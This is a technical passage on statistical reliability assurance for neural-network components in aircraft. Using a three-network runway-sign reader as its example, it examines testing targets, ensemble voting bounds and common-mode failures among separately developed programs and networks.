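This defence is fair as long as the engineers test the requirement on whole encounters, which is also on Pai's list. The per-image requirement can't replace that test, since a network with persistent errors could meet the 0.1 limit and still miss far too many signs. Even for this minor failure condition, showing a miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter takes about 15,000 independent sign approaches without a miss, by the rule of three. Collecting those is much harder than collecting 26,393 images.

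The method has other limits, most of which Pai states. It assumes a working camera and a scene that contains nothing the network could mistake for a "no entry" sign. It leaves out false alarms and wrong labels, so its requirements are more optimistic than they should be. It also assumes that p stays constant, so the distribution of images must not change during the period the target covers.

### Weighting errors by how often their inputs occur

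Pai's p is an average over every image the camera might capture. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, show how to build such an average from its parts. They start from the operational profile, which is software engineers' term for the distribution of inputs in service, and they also measure reliability as the error on D.

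They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. If cell i receives a share Opᵢ of the inputs, and the classifier mislabels a fraction λᵢ of the inputs in that cell, the overall error is

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

Suppose the sign reader has an error of 0.05 per cent in clear light, 0.5 per cent in low sun and 3 per cent on wet signs. If 90 per cent of images show clear light, 8 per cent low sun and 2 per cent wet signs, its overall error is about 0.15 per cent. At a rainy airport where 72 per cent of images show clear light, 8 per cent low sun and 20 per cent wet signs, the same network has an overall error of about 0.68 per cent.

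Dong and colleagues use cells much smaller than these groups. They make each cell smaller than the distance that separates inputs with different correct labels, so every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate Opᵢ by smoothing collected data into a continuous distribution. To estimate λᵢ, they sample many inputs inside the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They then combine the estimates and their uncertainties.

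Their simplest experiment classifies points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The plain average error over the cells was 0.30 per cent, but the weighted error was 0.49 per cent, because the classifier's mistakes lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. The error on test data was higher, at 1.8 per cent, and Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust. But part of the gap could come from how they label cells that contain no data. They set the correct label by a vote among the classifier's own predictions, so a cell that it misclassifies entirely counts as having no error. They acknowledge that this fails where the classifier performs very badly.

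Camera images produce far too many cells to examine. Dong and colleagues compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test a random sample of small regions. They tried this on standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. The method still assumes that the collected data represent actual use. They say this may not hold, because developers often deliberately collect balanced training data.

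For the underwater vehicle, they also trace how a misclassified object could lead the vehicle too close to the equipment it inspects, and they place the classifier's error at the bottom of a fault tree. But their definition treats successive inputs as independent. Weighting by operational profile improves the error estimate for a single image, but it does not predict how many images in a row the classifier will get wrong.

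### Modelling the whole system over time

Estimating directly whether the aircraft will behave as it should avoids the conversion. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, do this for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway and should stay within 2 metres of the centreline. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller then steers.

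Asaadi and colleagues define an assurance measure as the probability that such a property holds, given what the system has observed. They calculate it with a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model in which the aircraft's position at each moment depends on its previous position and on the neural network's previous estimates. The model therefore accounts for how errors carry over from one moment to the next. It predicts the position over six steps of a third of a second each.

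In one simulated scenario, the model gave a probability of about 95 per cent that the aircraft was within 2 metres. The team counts the property as no longer holding once the probability of being outside that distance reaches 30 per cent. They chose this threshold with their industrial partners as a compromise between the risk of leaving the runway and the risk of stopping too often.

The statistical model could be much more reliable than the neural network. In simulated overcast weather at 12:15, one version of the neural network detected only 1 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres off. The statistical model detected 99 per cent of them but raised a false alarm in 20 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was within 2 metres.

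These probabilities can serve their purpose of helping a system decide when to slow down or stop, but they are far from a certification figure. Converting a 5 per cent doubt at one moment into a failure rate per flight hour requires knowing how often such moments occur and whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Asaadi and colleagues had difficulty getting enough useful data and describe their validation as not exhaustive.

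### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

The most direct approach is to run the complete system and count failures per hour. Engineers count only the final effect, so they need no assumption about how errors follow one another within an encounter. The approach works for lenient targets but takes far too long for the strictest ones, as this table shows for 95 per cent confidence.

| Target per hour | Hours without a failure | Time with 100 systems running day and night |
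|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Three billion hours is 50 times what a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly at 60,000 hours each. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the system would normally require restarting the test.

Two papers from 1993 established this argument for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't quantify reliability at this level. They also found that neither reliability growth models nor fault-tolerant software removed the need for excessive testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove errors, then extrapolate it. Fault-tolerant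 software relies on separately programmed versions failing independently, and dissimilar networks rely on the same assumption.

Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical target. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they explain that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the earlier paper. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but recognises that such tests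 can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Development assurance spares aviation this problem for ordinary software, but it returns if authorities require numbers for learned components, as Pai expects.

Testing encounters instead of flight hours helps a little because engineers can skip the cruise. With two "no entry" signs per four-hour flight, a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁵ missed signs per encounter. Showing this requires 150,000 independent encounters without a miss, and a target of 10⁻⁹ requires 1.5 billion. Simulation can supply encounters faster, but it only helps if it reproduces failures this rare.

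### What prior evidence would have to show

The usual reply is that engineers have some evidence before testing begins, and Bayesian statistics can reduce the testing needed by combining that evidence with the test results. Suppose the failure rate is either 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁶ per hour, and earlier evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence in the lower rate. Raising that confidence to 95 per cent would take about 750,000 hours without a failure, or 1/4,000 of the earlier figure.

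Most of the confidence in this example existed before the test began. The shorter test also depends on assuming that a bad system would fail at a thousand times the target rate. If the bad system instead fails at 10⁻⁸ per hour, the test takes 83 million hours, and at 2 × 10⁻⁹ it takes about 750 million. The prior evidence therefore has to make the target rate likely and rates slightly above it unlikely, because a test of feasible length can't do either.

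For some conventional programs, a mathematical proof that the code meets a complete specification could provide such evidence. It would support the belief that the program has no errors and therefore a failure rate of zero. The sign reader has no complete specification, and each of its networks has already mislabelled about 100 test images. Its engineers would instead have to argue that wrong labels almost never both last through an encounter and get past every later safeguard. These combinations of events are rare, and the engineers have hardly observed them.

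Dong and colleagues propose their own method as a source of prior evidence, because it uses both the operational profile and the results of robustness tests. They also say that prior knowledge is hard to gather for machine learning, because classifiers are not robust and images have many dimensions. In their image experiments, the normally trained classifiers had test errors of 2.4 and 8.5 per cent, so the method has so far been little tested at rates near 10⁻⁹.

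The service record of an earlier sign reader might be better evidence, but even 60 million flight hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. A retrained network is also a different function that may fail on different signs, so the engineers would need a reason to believe that its dangerous errors are no more common than the old network's.

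## What an ensemble guarantees when its members are unbounded

The sign reader uses three networks because its engineers expect the vote to be wrong less often than any single network. Several theorems support that expectation, but each depends on a premise about the members that the engineers may be unable to justify if the members are unbounded.

Here, the vote is wrong whenever it does not return the correct label, so "no reading" is also an error. With three networks, the vote is wrong exactly when at least two of them are wrong. If only one is wrong, the other two outvote it with the correct label.

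### The jury theorem

The oldest of these results is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors decide independently and each is correct with the same probability, above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right majority decision. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the theorem as the starting point of ensemble methods.

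For three members that each err with probability e, the vote errs with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

The first term covers the cases in which exactly two members are wrong, and the second covers the case in which all three are wrong. If e is 40 per cent, the vote errs 35.2 per cent of the time, so voting helps. If e is 60 per cent, the vote errs 64.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single member. Adding members at that error rate raises the vote's error further, to 68.3 per cent with five members, 73.3 per cent with nine and about 98 per cent with 101. *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* (2019) includes a proof that, as the number of independent voters grows, the accuracy of the majority tends to 1 if each voter is right more than half the time, and to 0 if each is right less than half the time.

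With 20 labels, the system is less likely to adopt a wrong label, because two networks that are both wrong may return different labels. If the wrong votes were spread evenly over the other 19 labels, three networks that each err 60 per cent of the time would adopt a wrong label on only about 6 per cent of images and report no reading on 59 per cent. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024) makes the same assumption to extend the jury theorem to several labels. The assumption is doubtful for runway signs, because a network that misreads a dirty "27" is much more likely to return "21" than "no entry".

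The premise that each member is right more than half the time is itself a performance lower bound, of 50 per cent. A network that scored 99 per cent in testing can meet this bound on average but fail it in a particular condition, such as snow on the signs, where the vote could be worse than one network. Independence is even harder to justify, because networks trained on similar data tend to misread the same images.

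### Boosting

Boosting builds an ensemble without requiring its members' errors to be independent. The best-known version, AdaBoost, handles two labels, such as "no entry" and "anything else". It gives all training images equal weight at first and trains one member per round. After each round, it raises the weights of the images the new member got wrong and lowers the others, so that this member would score exactly 50 per cent on the reweighted images. The next member therefore has to do well on images the last one misread. At the end, all the members vote, and the votes of more accurate members count for more.

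The guarantee requires every member to beat chance by some margin γ, so that its error on the weighted images of its own round is at most 1/2 − γ. Each round then multiplies an upper bound on the ensemble's training error by √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²). After T rounds,

training error ≤ exp(−2γ²T)

With γ = 0.1, each member needs to be right on only 60 per cent of the weighted training images. The upper bound on the ensemble's training error is then 13.5 per cent after 100 rounds and below one in 10,000 after 461, so an ensemble trained on 10,000 images would get all of them right by that point. If γ is zero, the bound stays at 100 per cent however many members the engineers add.

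Engineers can check this premise during training because they have the correct labels they need to calculate each member's weighted error. But the conclusion covers only the training images. If conditions in service differ so much that three members with equal votes each err independently 60 per cent of the time, the vote again errs 64.8 per cent of the time. If the engineers knew this, they could reverse each member's answer and get a useful classifier, but they would need correct labels from service to find out or to reweight the members there.

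### Three networks at 1 per cent

Suppose the engineers know that each of the three networks misclassifies exactly 1 per cent of images. They still don't know how often the vote is wrong, because that depends on which images each network misclassifies. The table shows four possibilities for 10,000 images, of which each network misclassifies 100.

| How the errors overlap | Images the vote gets wrong | Error of the vote |
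|---|---|---|
| No image is misread by two networks | 0 | 0% |
| Errors are independent | About 3 | 0.03% |
| All three misread the same 100 images | 100 | 1% |
| Every misread image is misread by exactly two networks | 150 | 1.5% |

In the last case, each pair of the three networks shares a different set of 50 errors. Each network still makes 100 errors, but the vote makes 150. The vote cannot make more than this, because the networks make 300 errors in all and each wrong vote requires at least two of them.

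In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 patterns in which three classifiers can each label exactly six of ten objects correctly. The accuracy of the majority vote ranges from 40 to 90 per cent. In 12 patterns it exceeds the 64.8 per cent expected from independent classifiers, in 11 it equals the 60 per cent of a single classifier, and in five it is below 60 per cent. In the worst pattern, voting increases the error rate by half, from 40 to 60 per cent. The worst-case increase is also half when each classifier is 90 per cent accurate on 20 objects, with the error rate rising from 10 to 15 per cent. Kuncheva and colleagues add that nobody knows which patterns are most likely in practice.

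An ensemble would do better if its members' errors coincided less often than independent errors do, but Ruta and Gabrys (2002) consider such classifiers very unlikely in real problems in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*. The 0.03 per cent in the table is therefore optimistic, and the engineers can't claim it without evidence of how much the members' errors overlap.

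### Twice the average error

One bound on the ensemble's error holds however the members' errors overlap and however many members there are. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) derive it in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* from the fact that at least half the members must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. This is also true with more than two labels.

Let W be the fraction of members that are wrong on a random image. Its average, E[W], is the average error of the members. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small:

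err(vote) ≤ P(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2 E[W]

If the members misclassify 1 per cent of images on average, their majority vote misclassifies at most 2 per cent. With three members the limit is 1.5 per cent, as in the table, because the vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. The limit is 5/3 of the average error rate for five members and approaches twice that rate as the ensemble grows.

Theisen and colleagues point out that the factor of two is exact for some ensembles, but they call those ensembles pathological. They give a condition, competence, under which the vote is never worse than the average member. For three networks whose majority vote is right on more than half the images, the condition is that images misread by exactly one network are at least as common as images misread by exactly two. The worst case in the table violates it, with 150 images misread by exactly two networks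 and none misread by exactly one. Competence held broadly in their experiments with image, text and tabular data. But an applicant would have to check it on labelled images, which the engineers could instead use to count how often the vote is wrong.

The average also includes the error of any unbounded member, which could be as high as 100 per cent. If two networks have errors of 1 per cent and the third's error is unknown, the average could be as high as 34 per cent, and the three-member version of the bound would then limit the vote's error only to 51 per cent.

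### Using disagreement to tighten the bound

The average error does not show whether the members make the same mistakes. Masegosa and colleagues therefore use the joint error of two members, which is the probability that both are wrong on the same image. If W is at least 1/2, then W² is at least 1/4, so Markov's inequality gives

err(vote) ≤ 4 E[W²]

Here E[W²] is the average joint error over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. For three independent networks at 1 per cent, the new bound is 1.36 per cent, far above the true 0.03 per cent, mainly because the average includes each member's pairing with itself. With 100 independent members, these pairings matter much less and the bound drops to about 0.08 per cent. If all the members are identical, however, the bound is 4 per cent, twice the simpler bound.

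With only two labels, engineers can replace joint error with disagreement. When two members disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their joint error equals their average error minus half their rate of disagreement. The bound becomes

err(vote) ≤ 4 × (average error) − 2 × (average disagreement)

Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so the engineers could use hours of unlabelled film from taxiing aircraft. However, as a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect this version to be better than the joint-error bound only if the number of unlabelled images exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones. For 10,000 labelled images, that means more than 100 million unlabelled ones.

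Unlabelled film can't replace the bound on average error either, because disagreement between networks gives only a lower bound on their error. If two networks disagree on 2 per cent of images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images, so their average error is at least 1 per cent. But if they never disagree, both may be perfect or both may make the same mistakes.

More disagreement does not always mean a better vote, either. Brown and Kuncheva (2010) split the error of the vote into the average error of the members, minus "good" diversity, plus "bad" diversity. In the worst case in the table above, on each of the 150 images, one network is right and the other two outvote it. This bad diversity raises the error from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

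The refinements have had mixed results in practice. Masegosa and colleagues tested them on random forests, each an ensemble of 100 decision trees. The simple bound of twice the average error was the tightest in most cases, and the joint-error bound was the tightest for five of the 16 data sets. The joint-error bound was more useful for weighting the trees' votes. Choosing weights to minimise the simple bound put nearly all the weight on a few trees and reduced accuracy on new data. Minimising the joint-error bound typically avoided this.

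Neural networks may also disagree too little for voting to help much. Theisen and colleagues prove that voting in a competent ensemble reduces error, relative to the members' average, by at most the ratio of average disagreement to average error. If the networks err on 1 per cent of images and disagree on 0.3 per cent, voting can remove at most 30 per cent of the errors. In their experiments with image classifiers and language models, ensembles of networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly tended to have low ratios, often below 1, and gained less from voting than other ensembles.

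### A bound for majority votes on altered images

Vidot's 2022 thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, applied bounds of this kind with aircraft certification in mind. Vidot wrote it in Toulouse, in a joint project with Airbus. One chapter concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier return the wrong label.

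Most work on the subject considers the worst possible change to each image. Vidot instead draws changes at random from a distribution and bounds the probability that the majority vote mislabels a changed image. The proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound to limit the average error of members drawn at random from a distribution Q, then doubles that bound to cover the vote weighted by Q. One difficulty of applying PAC-Bayes to a single network is that the bound covers networks drawn at random, not the one deployed. Vidot avoids this because the classifier on the aircraft would be the vote, which the doubled bound covers.

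The members were decision trees, and the main example was telling handwritten ones from sevens. Vidot used about 7,000 images to build the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to set the final weights and calculate the bound. An attack algorithm searched for harmful changes to each image, and small random variations of the changes it found produced 100 altered copies per image. A vote trained to resist this attack mislabelled 2.1 per cent of the altered test images, and the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate was 6.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Without such training, the vote mislabelled 26.3 per cent, and the limit was 57.7 per cent.

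A guarantee within about three times the measured error is much better than the bounds above 100 per cent that theory often gives for deep networks. But the task has only two labels and small, clean images, and the altered copies contain nothing like snow or a wet lens. Vidot concludes that engineers still have to verify robustness, because the guarantee is only probabilistic. The method also needs a bound on the ensemble's members, since its first step is to bound their average error.

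### How many unbounded members a majority can tolerate

An ensemble can keep a guarantee even if nothing at all is known about some of its members. Suppose it has 2f + 1 members, of which f are unbounded. A wrong vote takes at least f + 1 wrong members. Only f of these can be unbounded, so at least one bounded member must be wrong too. The vote can therefore be wrong only on images where some bounded member is wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the bounded members' errors:

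err(vote) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_{f+1}

For the sign reader, f is 1. If two networks have error bounds of 1 per cent and the third has no known bound, the vote errs on at most 2 per cent of images, even if the third network is wrong on every image and its errors coincide with the others' in the most harmful way. The bound from the average error was much higher, at 51 per cent, because that calculation did not account for which members were unbounded.

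The vote's error rate reaches the limit of 2 per cent if the two bounded networks misread different images and the third misreads all of those too. The limit would fall only to 1.99 per cent if the two bounded networks made errors independently, but to 1 per cent if they misread exactly the same images.

The argument extends to any number u of unbounded members up to f. The vote is then wrong only if at least f + 1 − u bounded members are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of the bounded members' errors divided by f + 1 − u. The table applies this to ensembles whose bounded members each have an error of at most 1 per cent.

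| Members | Unbounded members | Bound on the vote's error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 5 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 3 | None |

An ensemble with f + 1 unbounded members has no guaranteed level of performance. Two unbounded networks could return the same wrong label for every image and outvote a third network that was always right. All three sign-reading networks are unbounded, so the majority vote gives the engineers no guarantee.

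Even where the ensemble has a bound, it is higher than that of one bounded member. If the engineers knew which two networks had bounds of 1 per cent, they could install one of them alone and claim 1 per cent instead of 2. The vote is useful when they can't tell which member is unreliable. For example, they might have established bounds for all three networks but worry that one will become unreliable in service. The 2 per cent bound then holds whichever network it is.

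That use requires a reason to believe that at most one network will lose its bound. The reason is weak if the engineers tested all three networks on the same images. If those images include no snow, or the annotators made systematic mistakes, all three bounds could be wrong at once.

The chances that each bound is wrong also add up. If each of two bounds has 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that both hold may be only 90 per cent. To claim 95 per cent for the vote, the engineers would calculate each bound at 97.5 per cent. If each network makes 100 errors in 10,000 images, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 1.2 per cent for each network and 2.4 per cent for the vote.

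### Testing the ensemble as one classifier

The engineers can bound the ensemble's error without bounding each member's. Three frozen networks and a fixed voting rule together form one function that takes an image and returns a label or no reading. The methods for bounding a single network's error from held-out images treat the network as a black box, so they work equally well for the ensemble. The engineers run the complete system on the test images, count its wrong labels and calculate one bound.

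Testing the vote directly accounts for any overlap in the networks' errors, so nobody has to estimate it. If the errors were independent, the vote would get about three of the 10,000 test images wrong. The exact method would then give a bound of 0.08 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, far below the 1.5 per cent that the engineers could claim from the members' errors alone. If all three networks misread the same 100 images, the bound would be 1.18 per cent, the same as for one network.

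The drawback of testing the ensemble as one classifier is that the applicant gets no credit for redundancy. Suppose the majority vote of three networks may be wrong on at most one image in a million. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million independent images without a wrong vote, the same number a single network would need. If the engineers could assume that the networks err independently, each network would need an error rate of at most about 0.058 per cent. They could show this for all three at once, at the same confidence, with about 7,100 images that every network classifies correctly. Applicants therefore have a strong incentive to assume independence, since it would cut the number of test images by more than 99 per cent, and an authority has good reason to ask for evidence that the assumption holds.

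The test images must also meet the same conditions as for a single network. If the engineers replace one network or change its weight in the vote, they have a new classifier and must bound its error again.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, tested an ensemble and each of its members on a control task rather than a classification task. A simulated car has to overtake a slower one while another comes the other way, and a safety filter takes over from the ordinary controller when it predicts danger. They trained five filters that differed only in their random starting parameters. In 50 trials each, the filters completed the manoeuvre safely 92, 78, 98, 96 and 94 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the ordinary controller alone. The ensemble of all five did so 96 per cent of the time, so the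 member at 78 per cent did not lower the ensemble's rate much.

The ensemble achieved this without a vote. Tabbara and colleagues compared each filter's predictions with the outcomes from 10,000 simulated states, then calculated how much to subtract from its predictions to correct for overconfidence. When all five corrected predictions indicate danger, the car follows the filter with the most favourable one. The weakest filter had the largest correction, so the system was less likely to choose it. The ensemble could rely less on its worst filter because the team had measured every filter beforehand. Nobody has made such measurements for a truly unbounded member.

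In Tabbara and colleagues' results, the ensemble scored 96 per cent and its best member 98 per cent, a difference of one trial in 50, although they write that the ensemble matched its best member. An ensemble of only the first two filters scored 88 per cent, while the better of the two scored 92 per cent alone.

They acknowledge that the corrections may not hold in use, because the ensemble steers the car into situations that differ from those in which they measured the filters. They therefore base their final guarantee on running the complete system from randomly chosen starting positions and counting failures. Their formula gives the same limit as the exact method for held-out images, but applies it to whole manoeuvres instead of images. With two failures in 50 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

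## Shared errors and the case for dissimilar networks

If the engineers could assume that the three sign-reading networks err independently, they would need less than 1 per cent of the test images. Designers of redundant aircraft systems have long had a similar reason to assume independence, but they have learned to distrust that assumption because a single cause can make several redundant channels fail together, which is known as common-mode failure.

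In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew braked manually, stopping about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, note that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another such event. They also describe the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, which had two inertial reference units running identical software. A numeric overflow shut down the backup unit and then, for the same reason, the active one.

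Identical programs that receive identical inputs fail together, so adding copies gives no protection against a software fault. Three copies of one frozen network would likewise misclassify the same images. The usual remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task. In N-version programming, these programs run in parallel and a voter compares their outputs. Engineers can apply the same idea to learned classifiers by using dissimilar networks, which perform the same task but differ in architecture, data or training, in the hope that they err on different inputs.

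### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile.

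Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of tests for each program, because using the same set for all of them might have filtered out the shared faults they were looking for. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

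The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written by students at different universities also failed together. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which one Virginia program failed. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

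About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the shared faults. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

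Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they studied and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some proponents of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software from instructions. They used five such systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the task required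 the smallest circle containing them.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting did much less to prevent failures from shared mistakes. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

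### Why separate development is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a probability model of coincident errors, developed at NASA. The model explains why programs can fail together even when their developers never communicate.

Imagine that many teams each developed a sign-reading network by the same general method. Let θ(x) be the proportion of these networks that would misread image x. This is the difficulty of the image, which might be near zero for a clean sign in clear light and high for a dirty sign in low sun. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their networks misread a given image x is θ(x)². The chance that both misread an image X drawn at random from service is the average of this quantity:

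P(both wrong) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

Engineers who assumed independence would calculate the probability that both networks are wrong as the squared mean error. The variance of difficulty is never negative, so on average two separately developed networks are wrong together at least as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The two rates are equal only if all images are equally difficult.

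Even a few difficult images can make a large difference. Suppose each network errs half the time on 1 per cent of images and 0.1 per cent of the time on the rest. Its mean error is then 0.6 per cent, and squaring that gives 0.0036 per cent. The true chance of a joint error is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.25%

This is about 70 times the estimate that assumes independent errors, and almost all of it comes from the difficult images. A majority vote of three such networks would err on about 0.5 per cent of images, which is barely better than one network. Assuming independence gives 0.011 per cent.

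These are averages over all the networks that the teams might have produced, so a particular pair could share more or fewer errors. Redundancy can also fail to help. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) give a condition under which several versions are better than one. In the sign example, voting makes an error more likely on any image that more than half of the possible networks would misread.

### Making networks deliberately different

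The model assumes that every team finds the same images difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that must use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the chance of a joint error is

P(both wrong) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the aim as finding methods where what is difficult for one is easy for another.

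Suppose networks built by method A err half the time in low sun, and networks built by method B err half the time on wet signs. Each condition covers a separate 1 per cent of images, and each kind of network errs 0.1 per cent of the time outside its own weak condition. Each still has a mean error of 0.6 per cent, but the chance of a joint error is now 0.0011 per cent, less than a third of the estimate that assumes independent errors. Littlewood reached a similar result in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* by generalising a model of hardware redundancy.

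Versions built by deliberately different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent versions would, but only if the covariance is negative. The engineers can't assume it is, because some images, such as those of signs in thick fog, will probably be difficult for every method. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for how best to vary the methods when two out of three versions must agree, as in the three-network vote.

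Evidence is mixed on whether obvious differences in method produce different failures. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs, which found that using different programming languages made programs more diverse but that redundancy helped less as the individual programs became more reliable. Language made less difference in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures they could compare, 81 were pairs in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

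*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between diversity in how teams work, in the products they build, and in how those products fail. Engineers can arrange for teams to work differently and can inspect the products for differences, but redundancy is useful only if the products fail differently.

### What separately trained networks share

For ordinary software, the most obvious shared cause of failure is a wrong specification, because every team that follows it correctly will write a faulty program. For a learned classifier, the training images and labels largely specify what it should do. If all three sign-reading networks train on the same images, and none shows snow, all three may misread signs in snow. If the annotators labelled dirty "27" signs as "21", all three will learn the mistake.

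A simulator can cause shared errors even if each team generates its own images. If it draws every sign with sharp letters and even lighting, no network will train on faded paint or the shadow of a wing. The sign reader's three networks also share one camera, so a drop of water on its lens would blur the same letters in all three inputs. Separate cameras, like the three in an FAA-sponsored runway system, would help with the water but not with fog.

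Pre-trained parameters are a less obvious source of shared errors. Engineers usually start a large image network from parameters already fitted to a large general collection of photographs, then continue training on their own images. Two networks with different architectures, trained on different sign images, can therefore still have learned to recognize edges, textures and letters largely from the same photographs.

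The engineers can separate most of these sources, at some cost, by commissioning a second set of images and labels, using another simulator and choosing different starting parameters. But the networks must still read the same signs, and some signs are hard for any camera or network to read. Theisen and colleagues also found low ratios of disagreement to error for large networks, which suggests that such networks share many of their mistakes.

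### Two networks reading handwritten digits

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured how often pairs of classifiers make the same mistake. They trained five small networks to read handwritten digits, using the same 60,000 images from the standard MNIST dataset. Two networks were fully connected, so each neuron receives a signal from every neuron in the previous layer. The other three were convolutional, so they scan the image for small local patterns. Networks of the same type differed only in the number of bits used for their parameters or for the values passed between layers.

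Doran and Reif ran the networks in pairs on 10,000 test images. Each pair returned a digit if both networks agreed on it and "undecided" otherwise. The table shows three of the ten pairs. The last column is the product of the two networks' error rates, which is the highest rate of identical wrong answers one would expect if their errors were independent.

| Pair | Undecided | Same wrong digit | Independent estimate |
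|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 0.73% | 1.12% | 0.024% |
| One fully connected, one convolutional | 1.58% | 0.19% | 0.007% |
| Two convolutional networks | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.002% |

Across the ten pairs, the undecided rate ranged from 0.30 to 1.58 per cent, and the rate of identical wrong answers from 0.17 to 1.12 per cent. Pairs with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer about 46 to 147 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, compared with about 27 to 37 times for pairs with different architectures. Using different architectures therefore made the networks' errors less dependent, but still far from independent.

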